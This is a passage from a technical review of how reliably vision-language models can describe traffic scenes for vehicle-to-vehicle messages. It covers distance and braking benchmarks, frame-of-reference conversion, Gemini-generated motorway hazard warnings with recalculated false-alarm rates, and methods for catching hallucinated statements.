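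The model still had difficulty estimating speed after training. Some of the errors could again come from the answer key, which an automatic system produced from laser-scanner and camera data. That system's speeds were off by 1.28 metres a second on average, while the test allows an error of only 1 metre a second for a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second. The test is also weak evidence about cyclists, because only 13 of the 409 marked road users were on bicycles. When the trained model had to predict a position three seconds ahead, its success rate fell to 38.9 per cent, mostly because many road users left the camera's view in that time.

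Models do better when the answer is a word rather than a number. In the questions from other datasets, GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen2.5-VL both got 92 per cent right when asked which of two objects was further to the left or right. When asked which was in front, they got 79 and 61 per cent right, respectively. It is therefore safer for a VLM to write "the cyclist is left of the van" than "the cyclist is 20 metres away", but the first is less useful to a car that cannot detect the van.

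*SURDS* is a set of 9,250 test questions about driving scenes, covering orientation, depth, position in the image, distance between objects, left-right order and front-back order. *OmniDrive-R1* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 12.6 out of 100, a version with ten times as many parameters scored 33.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32.8. A larger model helps, but newer models have overtaken all three, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current commercial model would do.

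### The view from a bicycle

In *From Steering to Pedalling*, Nakka and Nakka (2026) tested at least 31 models, by their own count, on 2,009 multiple-choice questions about street scenes in Munich. They wanted to find out whether a VLM could advise a cyclist. They took the pictures from a cyclist's position, mostly in light traffic, and asked about signs and lanes. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a VLM in a car would notice a cyclist.

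Two of its eight tasks are still relevant to traffic messages. One tests whether models can tell which of two marked traffic signs is closer, or whether one is to the left or right of the other. The best models got 78.8 per cent right, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.1 got 63.7 per cent, and the best model trained specially for driving got only 57.5 per cent. This fits the earlier finding that driving models can choose sensible manoeuvres without correctly identifying what is around them.

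The other task shows two frames taken a short time apart and asks which came first. No model scored above 58.6 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only 111 questions. A person can usually tell because a sign looks larger in the later frame. A model that can't put the frames in order has no sound basis for saying whether a vehicle is approaching or moving away.

The models also struggled to match signs to lanes. When asked which lane was for cyclists, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly in 72.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.1 in 59.9 per cent. Nakka and Nakka found that models often assigned a sign to the lane nearest its pole. A message such as "cyclist in the cycle lane" could similarly report a real cyclist but name the wrong lane.

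### Hidden vehicles at one German junction

The tests so far cover things the camera can see. *D2-V2X* (Richard, Varghese and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden vehicles, the main reason for having V2X. Its 8,500 items come from recordings made at a single German junction by a car, four roadside cameras, and laser scanners on both the car and the roadside. Each item has a question, a written line of reasoning and an answer. In one sample item, a van hides a car 37 metres to the southeast, and the expected advice is to monitor the hidden car.

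The researchers gave the questions to Qwen3-VL-8B, first zero-shot and then after several kinds of training:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Mean distance error, visible objects (m) | Hidden objects found, % | Hidden objects found and placed within 10 m, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 40.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, car's own sensors only | 8.8 | 16 | 8 |
| Trained, shared images and a laser-scan map | 9.0 | 14 | 7 |
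| Trained, shared laser data, no written reasoning | 7.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Trained, shared laser data, written reasoning | 9.2 | 24 | 11 |

An average error of 40 metres is so large that guessing 30 metres for every object would probably have been more accurate. The researchers calculated this error only for visible objects that they could match to something in the model's answer, so it excludes objects the model invented or overlooked.

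Most of the improvement in distance came from training, and none from sharing data. The version with only the car's own sensors placed visible objects slightly more accurately than the full system. Shared laser data raised the share of hidden objects found from 16 to 24 per cent, but more than half of the objects the full system found were over 10 metres from where it placed them.

The 16 per cent is puzzling, because the car's own sensors should not be able to detect a hidden vehicle. The researchers may have used a flat map to work out which objects were hidden, so a lorry visible above a parked car would have counted as hidden. Or the model may have learned where vehicles usually wait at this junction, since the test scenes came from the same place as the training scenes. Some of the full system's 24 per cent could also come from such guesses, which would fail at any other junction.

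The laser scanner is too precise to account for the remaining error of about 9 metres. In Ishihara and colleagues' recordings, a conventional detector using laser and camera data placed the objects it found to within 14 centimetres on average. D2-V2X has to compress the whole laser scan into 1,024 tokens before the VLM can use it, and loses much of the detail. The VLM also failed to locate the objects it described in the car's camera image, where the boxes it drew overlapped with the true boxes by only about 1 per cent.

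When asked to write out its reasoning, the model found eight times as many hidden objects, but its distance estimates for visible ones became about a fifth less accurate. Richard and colleagues consider the distance error too large for safe use on the road. A sender with a laser scanner could avoid much of this error by taking the distance from the detector and using the VLM only for the wording.

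### Noticing that a vehicle brakes

Tests of whether VLMs notice braking seem to be rare. More broadly, most driving tests show one view at one moment, so they can't measure whether a model keeps track of objects over time. *DriveSpatial*, a set of about 15,600 questions from five driving datasets, was made to address this wider gap.

Some systems do generate text about brake lights. In an example from *NaviDriveVLM* (2026), the model's stated reason for planning to slow down is that the vehicle ahead is braking, "as indicated by its illuminated brake lights". The same output notes that the model's own car is already decelerating, and the model could have inferred the braking from that alone. The score printed with the example is the average distance between the planned path and the real one, 0.24 metres, so it doesn't measure whether the model was right about the brake lights.

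Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DriveStreamBench*, tested braking directly. A model receives a standing instruction, such as "Alert me when the lead vehicle brakes", and then watches a front-camera recording at two frames a second. Once a second it must either raise the alert or stay silent, without seeing any later frames. For braking, the alert counts as a hit if it comes within two seconds after the brake lights turn on. An early alert is wrong. Other recordings contain no braking, and there the model must stay silent throughout. The score combines the two results:

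alert score = 2 × hit rate × silence rate / (hit rate + silence rate)

A model that never raises the alert scores zero, and so does one that always does.

| Event | Qwen3-VL-32B, zero-shot | Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | Qwen3-VL-8B after training | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic light changes | 77.6 | 52.2 | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses | 65.9 | 54.3 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
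| Vehicle ahead starts moving | 36.0 | 23.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.1 | 17.2 | 67.4 | 92.1 |
| Vehicle cuts in from the next lane | 8.9 | 4.8 | 31.0 | 94.4 |

A combined score of 20.1 means that at least one of the two rates was no higher than 20.1 per cent. So the larger model either failed to report about four in five brakings at the right time or raised a false alarm in about four in five recordings without braking. People scored 92.1 at the same frame rate, although they could respond at any moment instead of once a second. Two frames a second therefore contain enough evidence to detect braking, and the models failed to use it.

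They did much better on single frames. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 91 per cent of simple recognition questions correctly, and 88 per cent of questions such as whether a vehicle was in the car's own lane. It scored only 57.6 on whether something had just happened, such as the car ahead slowing down, though that score combines missed events and false alarms and so is not strictly comparable with the other two. The results suggest that VLMs deserve more trust when they describe what is present than when they describe what is changing.

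The crossing scores are more encouraging for warnings about cyclists, and after training the small model scored almost as well as people. In one published example, some pedestrians stay behind a roadside railing for the whole recording, but after five seconds the untrained 8B model reports that somebody is crossing. As a V2X message, this would misdescribe where real people are and what they are doing, and it could make every car in range brake.

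Training on these events did not make the model better at recognizing events in general. Wang and colleagues left one type of event out of training at a time and found that training on the others hardly improved performance on it. On separate dashcam recordings in which someone suddenly emerges from a hidden area, the 8B model's score fell from 62.2 to 46.2 after training. The training and test recordings for the main events can also share routes, so the trained models may score lower in a new city.

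Two commercial models were run on a shortened version of the test, with extended reasoning switched off. Over all five events, GPT-5.4 averaged 53.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.3, compared with 43.1 for Qwen3-VL-32B on the same clips. Gemini's main fault was false alarms, which it raised in three quarters of the clips without an event. Both commercial models now have successors, which may well do better.

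Failing to notice a stationary vehicle would be worse than missing a brake light. In a case from *LightEMMA* (2025), a car rolls towards a vehicle stopped at a red light. Some VLMs planned to drive straight on as if neither the vehicle nor the light were there. Others recognised the situation but braked far too abruptly. One case can't show how common such failures are, but the study lists this one among its typical cases.

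### Whose right?

A sender may correctly write "cyclist on the right, 20 metres away", but the message is true only from the sender's position. For a car approaching from a side street, the same cyclist may be straight ahead or further away. "On the right" could also mean the right side of the road, or to the right of another vehicle the sender has just mentioned. According to *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026), most work on spatial reasoning in VLMs leaves out this dependence on point of view.

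An experiment in *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the receiving car's own VLM could imagine the sender's position and translate the message. The experiment compared questions about the camera's own left and right with questions about left and right from another position, such as that of a man in the picture. Removing the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance on the own-view questions by 14.8 per cent but raised it on the other-view questions by 1.1 per cent. The paper's explanation is that seeing a bag on the left of the picture interferes with working out that it is on the man's right. A receiving car's VLM would have the same difficulty, since it would see its own camera image while interpreting the message.

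Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, propose to do the geometry outside the model. Their conversion has three stages:

1. A language model parses the sentence into an object, a distance, an angle and a confidence between 0 and 1. Angles to the right are negative. In one example, the sender puts a pedestrian 4.2 metres to its right and 3.31 metres ahead, and the parser turns this into 5.35 metres at −51.9 degrees, with confidence 1.0.
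2. Ordinary arithmetic moves that point from the sender's frame of reference to the receiver's, using the position and heading of both cars.
3. A language model rewrites the result as a sentence from the receiver's point of view.

The arithmetic is exact if its inputs are, but the other two stages rely on language models and can introduce errors. Vague words cause the most trouble, because the parser has to replace them with numbers. In the published examples, "nearby" becomes 4 metres in one place and 5 in another, with a confidence of 0.3. A vehicle "nearby in front" of the sender can then reach the receiver as "nearby, 10 degrees to the front-right", which sounds like a measurement but is based on the parser's estimate.

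The confidence figure reflects how explicit the wording was. A clear description of a pedestrian who isn't there would get 1.0, and a cautious "somewhere ahead" would get a low value even if true. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues added their message checks one at a time but did not isolate the conversion, so it is hard to say how much the conversion contributes.

### One cyclist seen from two cars

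An example shows how the sender's errors change when another car uses the message. The sender faces north, and a cyclist is 20 metres away, 30 degrees to its right. This puts the cyclist 20 × sin 30° = 10 metres east and 20 × cos 30° = 17.3 metres north of the sender. The receiver is 40 metres east and 17.3 metres north of the sender, and it faces west. Subtracting the positions puts the cyclist 30 metres due west of the receiver, directly ahead of it. A house on the corner could easily hide the cyclist from the receiver's camera.

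The same calculation gives the receiver's picture for other versions of the message:

| What the message says | Where the receiver places the cyclist |
| --- | --- |
| 20 m away, 30° to the right (true) | 30 m ahead, in its path |
| The same, but the receiver doesn't convert it | 17 m ahead, 10 m to the right |
| 20 m away, 30° to the left | 50 m ahead, in its path |
| 29.2 m away, 30° to the right | 25 m ahead, 8 m to the right |
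| 10.8 m away, 30° to the right | 35 m ahead, 8 m to the left |
| 25 m away, 20° to the right | 31 m ahead, 6 m to the right |
| "Nearby, front-right", parsed as 5 m and 30° | 38 m ahead, 13 m to the left |

If the sender confuses left and right, the receiver still places a cyclist in its path, but 50 metres ahead instead of 30. Suppose the receiver is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, takes a second to react and then brakes evenly to stop at 50 metres. It would reach the cyclist at about 37 kilometres an hour. With the true distance, it could have stopped in time by braking hard, at about 6 metres per second squared.

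In the fourth row, the sender names the correct side but overstates the distance by 9.2 metres, the average error of the trained D2-V2X system. The receiver therefore places the cyclist about 8 metres to the right of its path. Traffic lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so the cyclist appears to be more than two lanes away, perhaps on the pavement. A car that relied on this message would have no reason to brake. In this layout, a distance error is more dangerous than confusing left and right, although the latter looks worse.

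The sideways shift depends on the angle between the sender's line of sight and the receiver's direction of travel:

sideways shift = distance error × sine of the angle between the two directions

Here the angle is 60 degrees, so the sideways error is 9.2 × 0.866 = 8.0 metres. If the receiver were driving along the sender's line of sight, the angle would be zero, and the same error would only make the cyclist seem nearer or further away. Cars usually approach a junction at large angles to each other, and junctions are also where buildings and parked vehicles are most likely to hide a cyclist.

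The sixth row uses an answer at the limit of what Ishihara and colleagues count as correct, with a distance 25 per cent too long and a bearing 10 degrees off. Even so, the message places the cyclist outside the receiver's path. A tolerance that is reasonable for a car judging its own surroundings can be too lenient for a car that informs others. Errors in the cars' own positions add to this and can reach several metres among tall buildings.

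The cyclist also keeps moving while the model generates the message. The fastest language message in the LACO experiments took 1.3 seconds, in which a rider heading south towards the receiver's lane at 5 metres a second would cover 6.5 metres. If the message correctly placed the rider 6.5 metres to the right of the receiver's path, the rider would be directly in front of the receiver by the time it arrived. The message would need a timestamp and the cyclist's speed and direction, but the models estimated speed worst.

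Sending map coordinates instead of "left" and "right" would remove the need to parse and rewrite sentences. The sender would convert the position once, using its own heading, and any receiver could then calculate where the cyclist is relative to itself. But if the coordinates came from a VLM's distance estimate, the 9.2-metre error would still put the cyclist 8 metres to the side.

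## Is a correctly formatted hazard warning also a true one?

A standard hazard warning uses coded fields, which avoid vague words like "nearby" and negatives that a receiving car could overlook. Tong, Solmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Framework for Road Situation Detection and C-ITS Message Generation*, had a VLM fill in such warnings from roadside camera images. (C-ITS, or Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems, is the usual European name for V2X services.) All the warnings had the correct format, but some warned of incidents that weren't there, and many gave the wrong cause or lanes.

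The test ran two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot on real images of Chinese motorways. It did not send the warnings to any cars.

### From a camera image to a radio message

Tong and Solmaz had presented a forerunner called ConnectGPT in 2024. It passed images from roadside cameras to GPT-4, which interpreted the traffic and generated standard safety messages, according to *A Survey on the Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). The practical tests used a small dataset and no other model. The newer system is part of ESERCOM-D, an EU-funded road project, and one of the paper's co-authors works for the Austrian motorway operator ASFINAG. It has four steps:

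1. Gemini decides whether the image shows a real hazard, such as a crash, a broken-down vehicle, an obstacle or flooding. Cones, signs and roadworks alone do not count. If there is a hazard, Gemini draws a box around the main object involved.
2. Depth Pro, an Apple model that estimates distances from a single picture, gives the distance from the camera to that object.
3. In a further request, Gemini fills in the direction of traffic, the number of lanes, which of them are closed, the cause and sub-cause, the speed limit and a rule for passing the hazard.
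4. Conventional software packs the values into the standard's binary form, ready for a roadside unit to broadcast.

The prompt in step 3 requires an answer in every field. The model must pick exactly one pair of cause and sub-cause from a list, and it must estimate a speed limit whether or not a sign is in view. This helps produce complete messages, but it also encourages guessing. The small open models tested by Nguyen and colleagues readily guessed when they lacked evidence. Some of this guessing is unnecessary, because a motorway operator already knows the number of lanes and the normal speed limit at each of its cameras and could look them up.

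### What a format check accepts

A format check passes any value within the range the standard permits for that field. ETSI's *TS 102 894-2* (2018), the dictionary that defines the fields, allows the cause to be any whole number from 0 to 255, but only 26 of these numbers have a meaning, such as 2 for an accident or 94 for a stationary vehicle.

In their paper, Tong and colleagues give 90 as the code for a dangerous road surface, but in the dictionary the code for that hazard is 9, and 90 is reserved for future use. This may be only a slip in the text, but a warning with cause code 90 would pass the format check and still not identify the hazard to the receiving car.

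Lane status is a string of up to 13 digits, one for each lane, with 1 for a closed lane and 0 for any other. On a three-lane road, all eight possible three-digit strings are valid, but only one is true at any given moment.

A perfect format score shows that both models reliably returned values that the software could encode. This is still somewhat useful, since a car can't read a malformed message. However, a warning about an imaginary crash can have exactly the same format as a warning about a real one.

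### The test on 103 images

Tong and colleagues took their images from TAD, a collection of traffic-camera videos made for accident detection. They removed near-duplicates, unrecognizable content and complicated motorway layouts unlike those in Europe, which left 103 images from 20 videos.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages in the correct format, % | 100 | 100 |
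| Incidents found, % | 100 | 100 |
| Warnings with a real incident, % | 93.0 | 84.1 |
| Cause right, % | 77.7 | 70.9 |
| Number of lanes right, % | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Lane status right, % | 47.6 | 44.7 |
| Average time per request, seconds | 2.64 | 12.29 |

The paper does not state how many images showed an incident, but the number can be calculated from its percentages. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 96.12 per cent of the 103 images correctly, so it made four mistakes. It missed no incidents, so all four were false alarms. If these were 7 per cent of its warnings, it sent 57 warnings, of which 53 were about real incidents. The other 50 images showed no incident. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 63 warnings, of which 53 were about real incidents and ten were false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore raised a false alarm on 8 per cent of the incident-free images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash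 on 20 per cent.

The scores for cause and lanes are harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues write that they assessed these fields only where the system had detected an incident. But no whole number of warnings out of 57 gives the reported 77.67 per cent, while 80 images out of 103 does. The other field scores also match whole numbers of images out of 103. Since 80 is more than 57, some images without a warning must have been counted as correct.

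The simplest explanation is that each image that correctly led to no warning counted as right in every field. There were 46 such images for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without them, the scores are much lower:

| Field right, among warnings sent | Gemini 2.0 Flash (57 warnings) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (63 warnings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | 34 (60%) | 33 (52%) |
| Number of lanes | 12 (21%) | 24 (38%) |
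| Lane status | 3 (5%) | 6 (10%) |

These figures rest on an inference from the paper's notes on its requests, which indicate that the team sent the second request only after the model had reported an incident. If the team instead asked for the fields on every image just for scoring, the published percentages would stand.

On this reading, the two models were about equally good at naming the cause of a real incident, with 34 and 33 right out of 53. The newer model's lower published score came almost entirely from its extra false alarms. The scores don't show which causes the models confused, and some mix-ups matter more to the receiving car than others. Mistaking a crash for a broken-down vehicle would probably change little, because a car should slow down and keep clear of both. But if a model mistakes a fallen tree for ice, the car may slow down without leaving the blocked lane.

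### Which lane is closed?

The scoring may partly explain the very low lane-status figures. The prompt defines 0 as an open lane and 1 as a closed one, as the standard requires, but the paper's description of the evaluation reverses these codes. If the answer key was also reversed, every correct string would have been marked wrong, and a string would have been marked right only if every lane in it was wrong. Three right answers out of 57 is about what one would expect from such a key. However, the reversal may exist only in the paper's text, in which case the models did perform this badly.

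Even with a corrected key, some of the warnings would still be wrong, because a string with the wrong number of digits can't be right. By the same inference, the two models counted the lanes correctly in only 21 and 38 per cent of their warnings.

A model could also get the order of the lanes wrong. The standard counts lanes outward from the central reservation. Where people drive on the right, the innermost lane is the driver's leftmost, but it appears on the right in the picture from a camera facing oncoming traffic. If the outermost of three lanes is blocked, the correct string is 001, but a model that reads the picture from left to right would write 100, which marks the innermost lane as blocked instead.

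The system derives its passing rule from the lane status, so the mistake would lead it to instruct a receiving car to pass on the right, where the blocked lane is. Tong and colleagues do not report how often the passing rule was correct. They also do not score the sub-cause, the speed limit or the distance, so it is unknown how well the warnings placed the hazard along the road.

### How many warnings would be true on a real motorway?

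The older model's warnings were true 93 per cent of the time because about half of the test images showed an incident, a far higher share than a live motorway camera would show. If one image in 1,000 showed an incident, each camera would see one half-hour incident about every three weeks. At that rate, even if the model found every incident, only about 1.2 per cent of its warnings would be true with a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent with a rate of 20 per cent, according to the formula applied earlier to the yes/no tests. A control room with 100 cameras, each checked once a minute, would get about eight false alarms a minute from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

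The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because they come from only 50 images. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 2 to 19 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 10 to 34 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the gap between the two models could be due to chance. Even at the lowest of these rates, only about 4 per cent of warnings would be true. Finding all 53 incidents is also compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 7 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because several images came from each video and are not independent.

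The rate on live cameras could be higher or lower. Removing unclear and complicated scenes probably made the test easier, but some incident-free images may come from the moments before a crash, and these could be harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

Half of the warnings would be true only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in 1,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require a test on about 3,000 independent incident-free images with no false alarms. The system could also wait until it detects an incident in several images in a row. If its mistakes were independent, requiring two images would reduce an 8 per cent false-alarm rate to 0.64 per cent, and about one warning in seven would then be true. But a fixed camera keeps showing the same piece of road, so a shadow that looks like debris in one image will often still be there in the next.

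An earlier study from the same project suggests that perfect detection is not typical. *Investigating Traffic Accident Detection Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Skender, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could detect a collision from up to three consecutive frames, taken by roadside cameras in the CARLA simulator. Half of the 100 scenarios contained a collision. The best model, Pixtral Large, found 83 per cent of the collisions, but its published scores imply that only about 62 per cent of its alarms were true. If it gave one verdict per scenario, it raised a false alarm in about half of the scenarios without a collision. Recognizing a collision at a junction is probably harder than recognizing an overturned lorry on a motorway.

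Skender and colleagues also ran the models again on the frames they had classified as accidents, this time with the road users outlined in colour. This raised Gemini 1.5's share of true alarms to 90 per cent, but the model then rejected many real accidents too. The researchers suggest using such models to assist human traffic supervisors. A supervisor could reject most false alarms before they reached the road, but could not keep up with eight a minute.

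### A delay of 95 metres or more

A car at 130 kilometres an hour, a common European motorway limit, travels about 95 metres in the 2.64 seconds that Gemini 2.0 Flash needed for one request, and about 444 metres in the 12.29 seconds that Gemini 2.5 Flash needed. A warning takes two requests, so the delay is about twice as long, plus the time for the depth estimate and the radio transmission.

The delay matters less for a stationary hazard than for the moving cyclist. A broken-down lorry is still in the same place 25 seconds later, so the warning remains as accurate as it was at the start. But with 1,500 vehicles an hour on the carriageway, about two would pass the lorry before the faster model's warning went out, and about ten before the slower model's. Cars further back would still get the warning in time.

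The standard also has codes for moving hazards. A wrong-way driver at 100 kilometres an hour would travel nearly 700 metres while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed its two requests, and the end of a growing queue moves back towards approaching traffic. The position reported by the slower model would be badly out of date for these events.

Newer models may be faster. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reports an in-car voice test in which GPT-5.2 took 3.1 seconds on average from start to finish and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7, including the time to transcribe the speech. The models had no images to process, so these figures give only a rough idea of how long a hazard warning would take.

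### Newer systems and road trials

Nobody appears to have repeated the hazard-warning test with a late-2026 model. The closest newer system, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Safety4DM*, turns road images into coded entries for a shared digital map that vehicles, roadside equipment and a data centre update. An entry gives one of four conditions (normal, floodwater, snow or obstacle) and a risk level from 0 to 3. The levels have measurable definitions. For example, floodwater is level 2 if its deepest point is 15 to 30 centimetres, and the model estimates the depth from objects such as tyres and kerbs.

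Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 6,000 real images, about a third of them from fixed traffic cameras. It was 89.83 per cent accurate, which is encouraging for a model that could probably run beside the road. Tong and colleagues also concluded that their system needed a specially trained model. But the task was narrower than filling in a hazard warning, because the model didn't have to count lanes or identify a crash or broken-down vehicle as the cause. The overall accuracy also combines false alarms, missed hazards and wrong levels, so it can't replace the 8 and 20 per cent in the calculation above.

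Tong and colleagues planned to try their system on a real motorway and then connect it to an automated car. ESERCOM-D runs until September 2027, and automatic lane-specific warnings are one of its three intended uses. JOANNEUM RESEARCH's *ESERCOM-D* page describes road tests of a different part of the project, a vehicle-mounted sensor that maps road wear, including a 165-kilometre drive that collected 600 gigabytes of data. It doesn't describe any trial of warnings written by a VLM.

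Equipment to broadcast such warnings is already in place on Austrian motorways. ASFINAG had installed 367 roadside units there and planned about 525 (ASFINAG, 2023). Its presentation shows a Volkswagen ID.3 receiving a roadworks warning.

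## Can the sender catch a false statement before it is sent?

A format check can't catch an invented crash. The sender is well placed to run a grounding check, which tests whether the message matches the scene, because it still has the image and often laser-scanner or radar data from the same moment. Researchers have tried five kinds. The model can review its own sentences, software can compare several descriptions of the same scene, an object detector can search for the things described, or the model can look again at the spot where it reported something. The sender can also generate the text from a list of detections instead of from the image.

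The evidence comes mostly from recorded images and from models released between 2023 and 2025, and none of the tests used actual V2X messages. Most of the checks work by deleting statements, so they can remove a fabrication but can't add a cyclist the model overlooked. Deleting a true statement may also create a new omission, so it matters how many true statements a check discards as well as how many false ones it catches.

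### Asking the model to check its own sentences

Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *BetterCheck*, tested self-checking on 500 front-camera images from 20 drives in the United States. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model describes the same image three times, in short sentences such as "There are cyclists."
2. Software splits the three captions into sentences.
3. The same model receives one sentence and one of the other captions, and answers yes or no to whether the caption supports the sentence.
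4. The system discards sentences that lack support.

The model doesn't receive the image in step 3, so the check can detect only inconsistencies between the captions. If all three mention the same nonexistent fire hydrant, the check won't catch the error.

People compared the sentences with the images to provide the answer key. They also compared them with the dataset's labels to find out how many road users each model had reported before the check:

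| Model | Sentences true before the check, % | False sentences caught, % | True sentences discarded, % | Road users reported, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 40.9 | 8.6 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA | 85.6 | 25.1 | 11.2 | 56.4 |
| MiniCPM-V | 94.8 | unclear | unclear | 25.6 |

The published self-check results for MiniCPM-V are identical to its results for overlooked road users, which is presumably a copying mistake.

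The check does better than deleting sentences at random. Discarding a random 9 per cent of GPT-4o's sentences would catch only about 9 per cent of the false ones. But GPT-4o wrote so few false sentences that nearly everything the check discarded was true. Out of 10,000 sentences, about 40 would be false, and the check would catch 16 of them while discarding about 850 true ones. For LLaVA, it would discard between two and three true sentences for each false one caught. The 40.9 per cent catch rate for GPT-4o is also uncertain, because only about 44 of its 1,500 captions contained a false sentence.

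Many of the discarded sentences were probably about trees and buildings, which a traffic message does not need. But if GPT-4o lost true sentences about road users at the same rate, the share of road users it reported would fall from 78 to 71 per cent.

It is unclear whether the check catches invented road users, the fabrications that matter most. The researchers report that no model invented any, and attribute this to the quality of the human labels. But good labels can't stop a model from inventing a pedestrian, so the zero may result from how they counted. LLaVA's false sentences were often about fire hydrants and parking meters. The test also doesn't show whether the check catches errors about a road user's position or movement, since sentences like "There are cyclists" give neither. A later study by the same group, *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive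 Perception Systems* (2026), concludes that such run-time checks are not enough on their own.

### Choosing the caption that agrees with the others

Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, also compare captions with each other, but they use arithmetic in place of a checking model. Their method converts each caption into an embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers that represents its meaning, so that captions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix *M*, which the method splits into two parts:

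*M* = *R* + *E*

*R* approximates the matrix using the few patterns that the captions share most strongly, with just enough patterns to account for 95 per cent of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. *E* contains the residuals, which are the differences between the matrix and *R*. The length of a caption's row in *E* is its hallucination score, and the system keeps the caption with the lowest score.

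Suppose three models describe a street with parked cars and a cyclist, and the third invents a pedestrian. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have only two numbers, one for the content that all three captions share and one for the pedestrian:

| Caption | Shared content | Pedestrian | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A cyclist is riding past parked cars." | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| "There are parked cars and a cyclist." | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
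| "A cyclist passes parked cars as a pedestrian steps out." | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

If each row is plotted as a point on a graph, the best single pattern is the line through the origin that passes closest to all three points. This line accounts for just over 95 per cent of the total, so the method needs no second pattern. Each residual is a point's distance from the line. The third caption is furthest from it, so the method correctly ranks that caption last.

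If the pedestrian is real and the first two models missed them, the captions are still the same, so the embeddings and residuals are too, and the method again ranks the third caption last. It picks a caption that omits somebody stepping into the road. The calculation doesn't use the image, so it can't distinguish a false pedestrian from a real one that only one model detected.

Long and colleagues tested the method on 300 images of real traffic, which they shrank to about 400 by 300 pixels to provoke more mistakes. Three small models, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, wrote the captions. GPT-4o used the dataset's object labels to mark the false sentences, and people checked its marks.

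| Method | Chosen captions without a false sentence, % |
| --- | --- |
| One caption from one model | 71 to 80 |
| Best of ten captions from one model | 73 to 81 |
| Three models debate and revise their captions | 79 to 82 |
| Best caption from all three models | 87 |

Comparing captions from the same model added 1 to 7 points, and using different models added more. The whole procedure took 0.84 seconds per scene, at most about half as long as the fastest debate, so it is one of the few checks that might be quick enough for a moving car.

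The 87 per cent is based on marks for invented objects, wrong attributes such as colour, and wrong positions, but not for omissions. A caption that mentions only the parked cars counts as a complete success even if there is a cyclist among them. In the researchers' example, the two captions with the lowest scores disagree about whether there is a pedestrian. The debates may also have encouraged omissions, because models tended to drop details that could cause disagreement.

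Some evidence from outside traffic suggests that a committee of models can find false text. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a system in which several models marked false passages in image descriptions, and a majority vote decided whether each character should be marked. The system came first in three of the four languages in a competition. But the models were trained for this task, and the competition didn't test whether they could detect what a description left out.

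### Bringing in an object detector

An object detector searches the image directly, so it can find road users whom the description leaves out. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Elimination and Semantic Enhancement Framework for Vision-Language Models in Traffic Scenarios*, built an early system of this kind called HCOENet. Its first half removes objects from a description:

1. A language model lists the objects that the description mentions.
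2. Two VLMs answer whether each object is in the image. If they disagree, a third decides.
3. The language model rewrites the description without the rejected objects.

Its second half adds missing objects to the description. A tagging model lists everything it recognizes in the image, and a detector called Grounding DINO tries to locate each item. If the detector finds something that the description lacks, a VLM writes a sentence about it.

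The main test used LLaVA-1.5-7B and the CODA dataset, which has 4,884 images of unusual road situations. Afterwards the model answered yes/no questions about which objects were present, with the description in its prompt. Half of the questions were about absent objects that are common in such scenes. The researchers published precision and recall, from which one can calculate how often the model wrongly reported an absent object:

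| Description | Present objects reported, % | Absent objects wrongly reported, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.1 | 57 |
| After the three VLMs remove objects | 80.5 | 45 |
| After the detector adds objects, with no removal | 90.1 | 61 |
| After both (HCOENet) | 88.3 | 52 |
| After both, but without the detector to confirm the tags | 94.2 | 85 |

The vote among the VLMs can only delete, so it reduced fabrications but caused more omissions. The detector then brought omissions below their original level, though it also restored some of the fabrications. The complete system produced fewer of both errors than the original description, and it is the only check here with evidence of reducing omissions as well as fabrications. The last row shows that without the detector, the tagging model would have added many objects that were not there.

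A rate of 52 per cent would still be far too high for a traffic message. Some of it may come from LLaVA's tendency to answer yes, because the test questioned the model instead of checking only the description. HCOENet also does not address misdescription, which Fan and colleagues leave for future work. It took about 22 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 300 metres. The language model's listing and rewriting took over half of that time, so a faster text model would help.

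A newer system could also use the detector to catch misdescriptions, by comparing the position stated in the message with the position of the detected object. This should work best if the sender has a laser scanner. Deciding what to do when the detector finds nothing is harder. Detectors are least reliable for objects unlike those in their training data, so a detector that could block any statement might block warnings about the unforeseen hazards that justified using free text.

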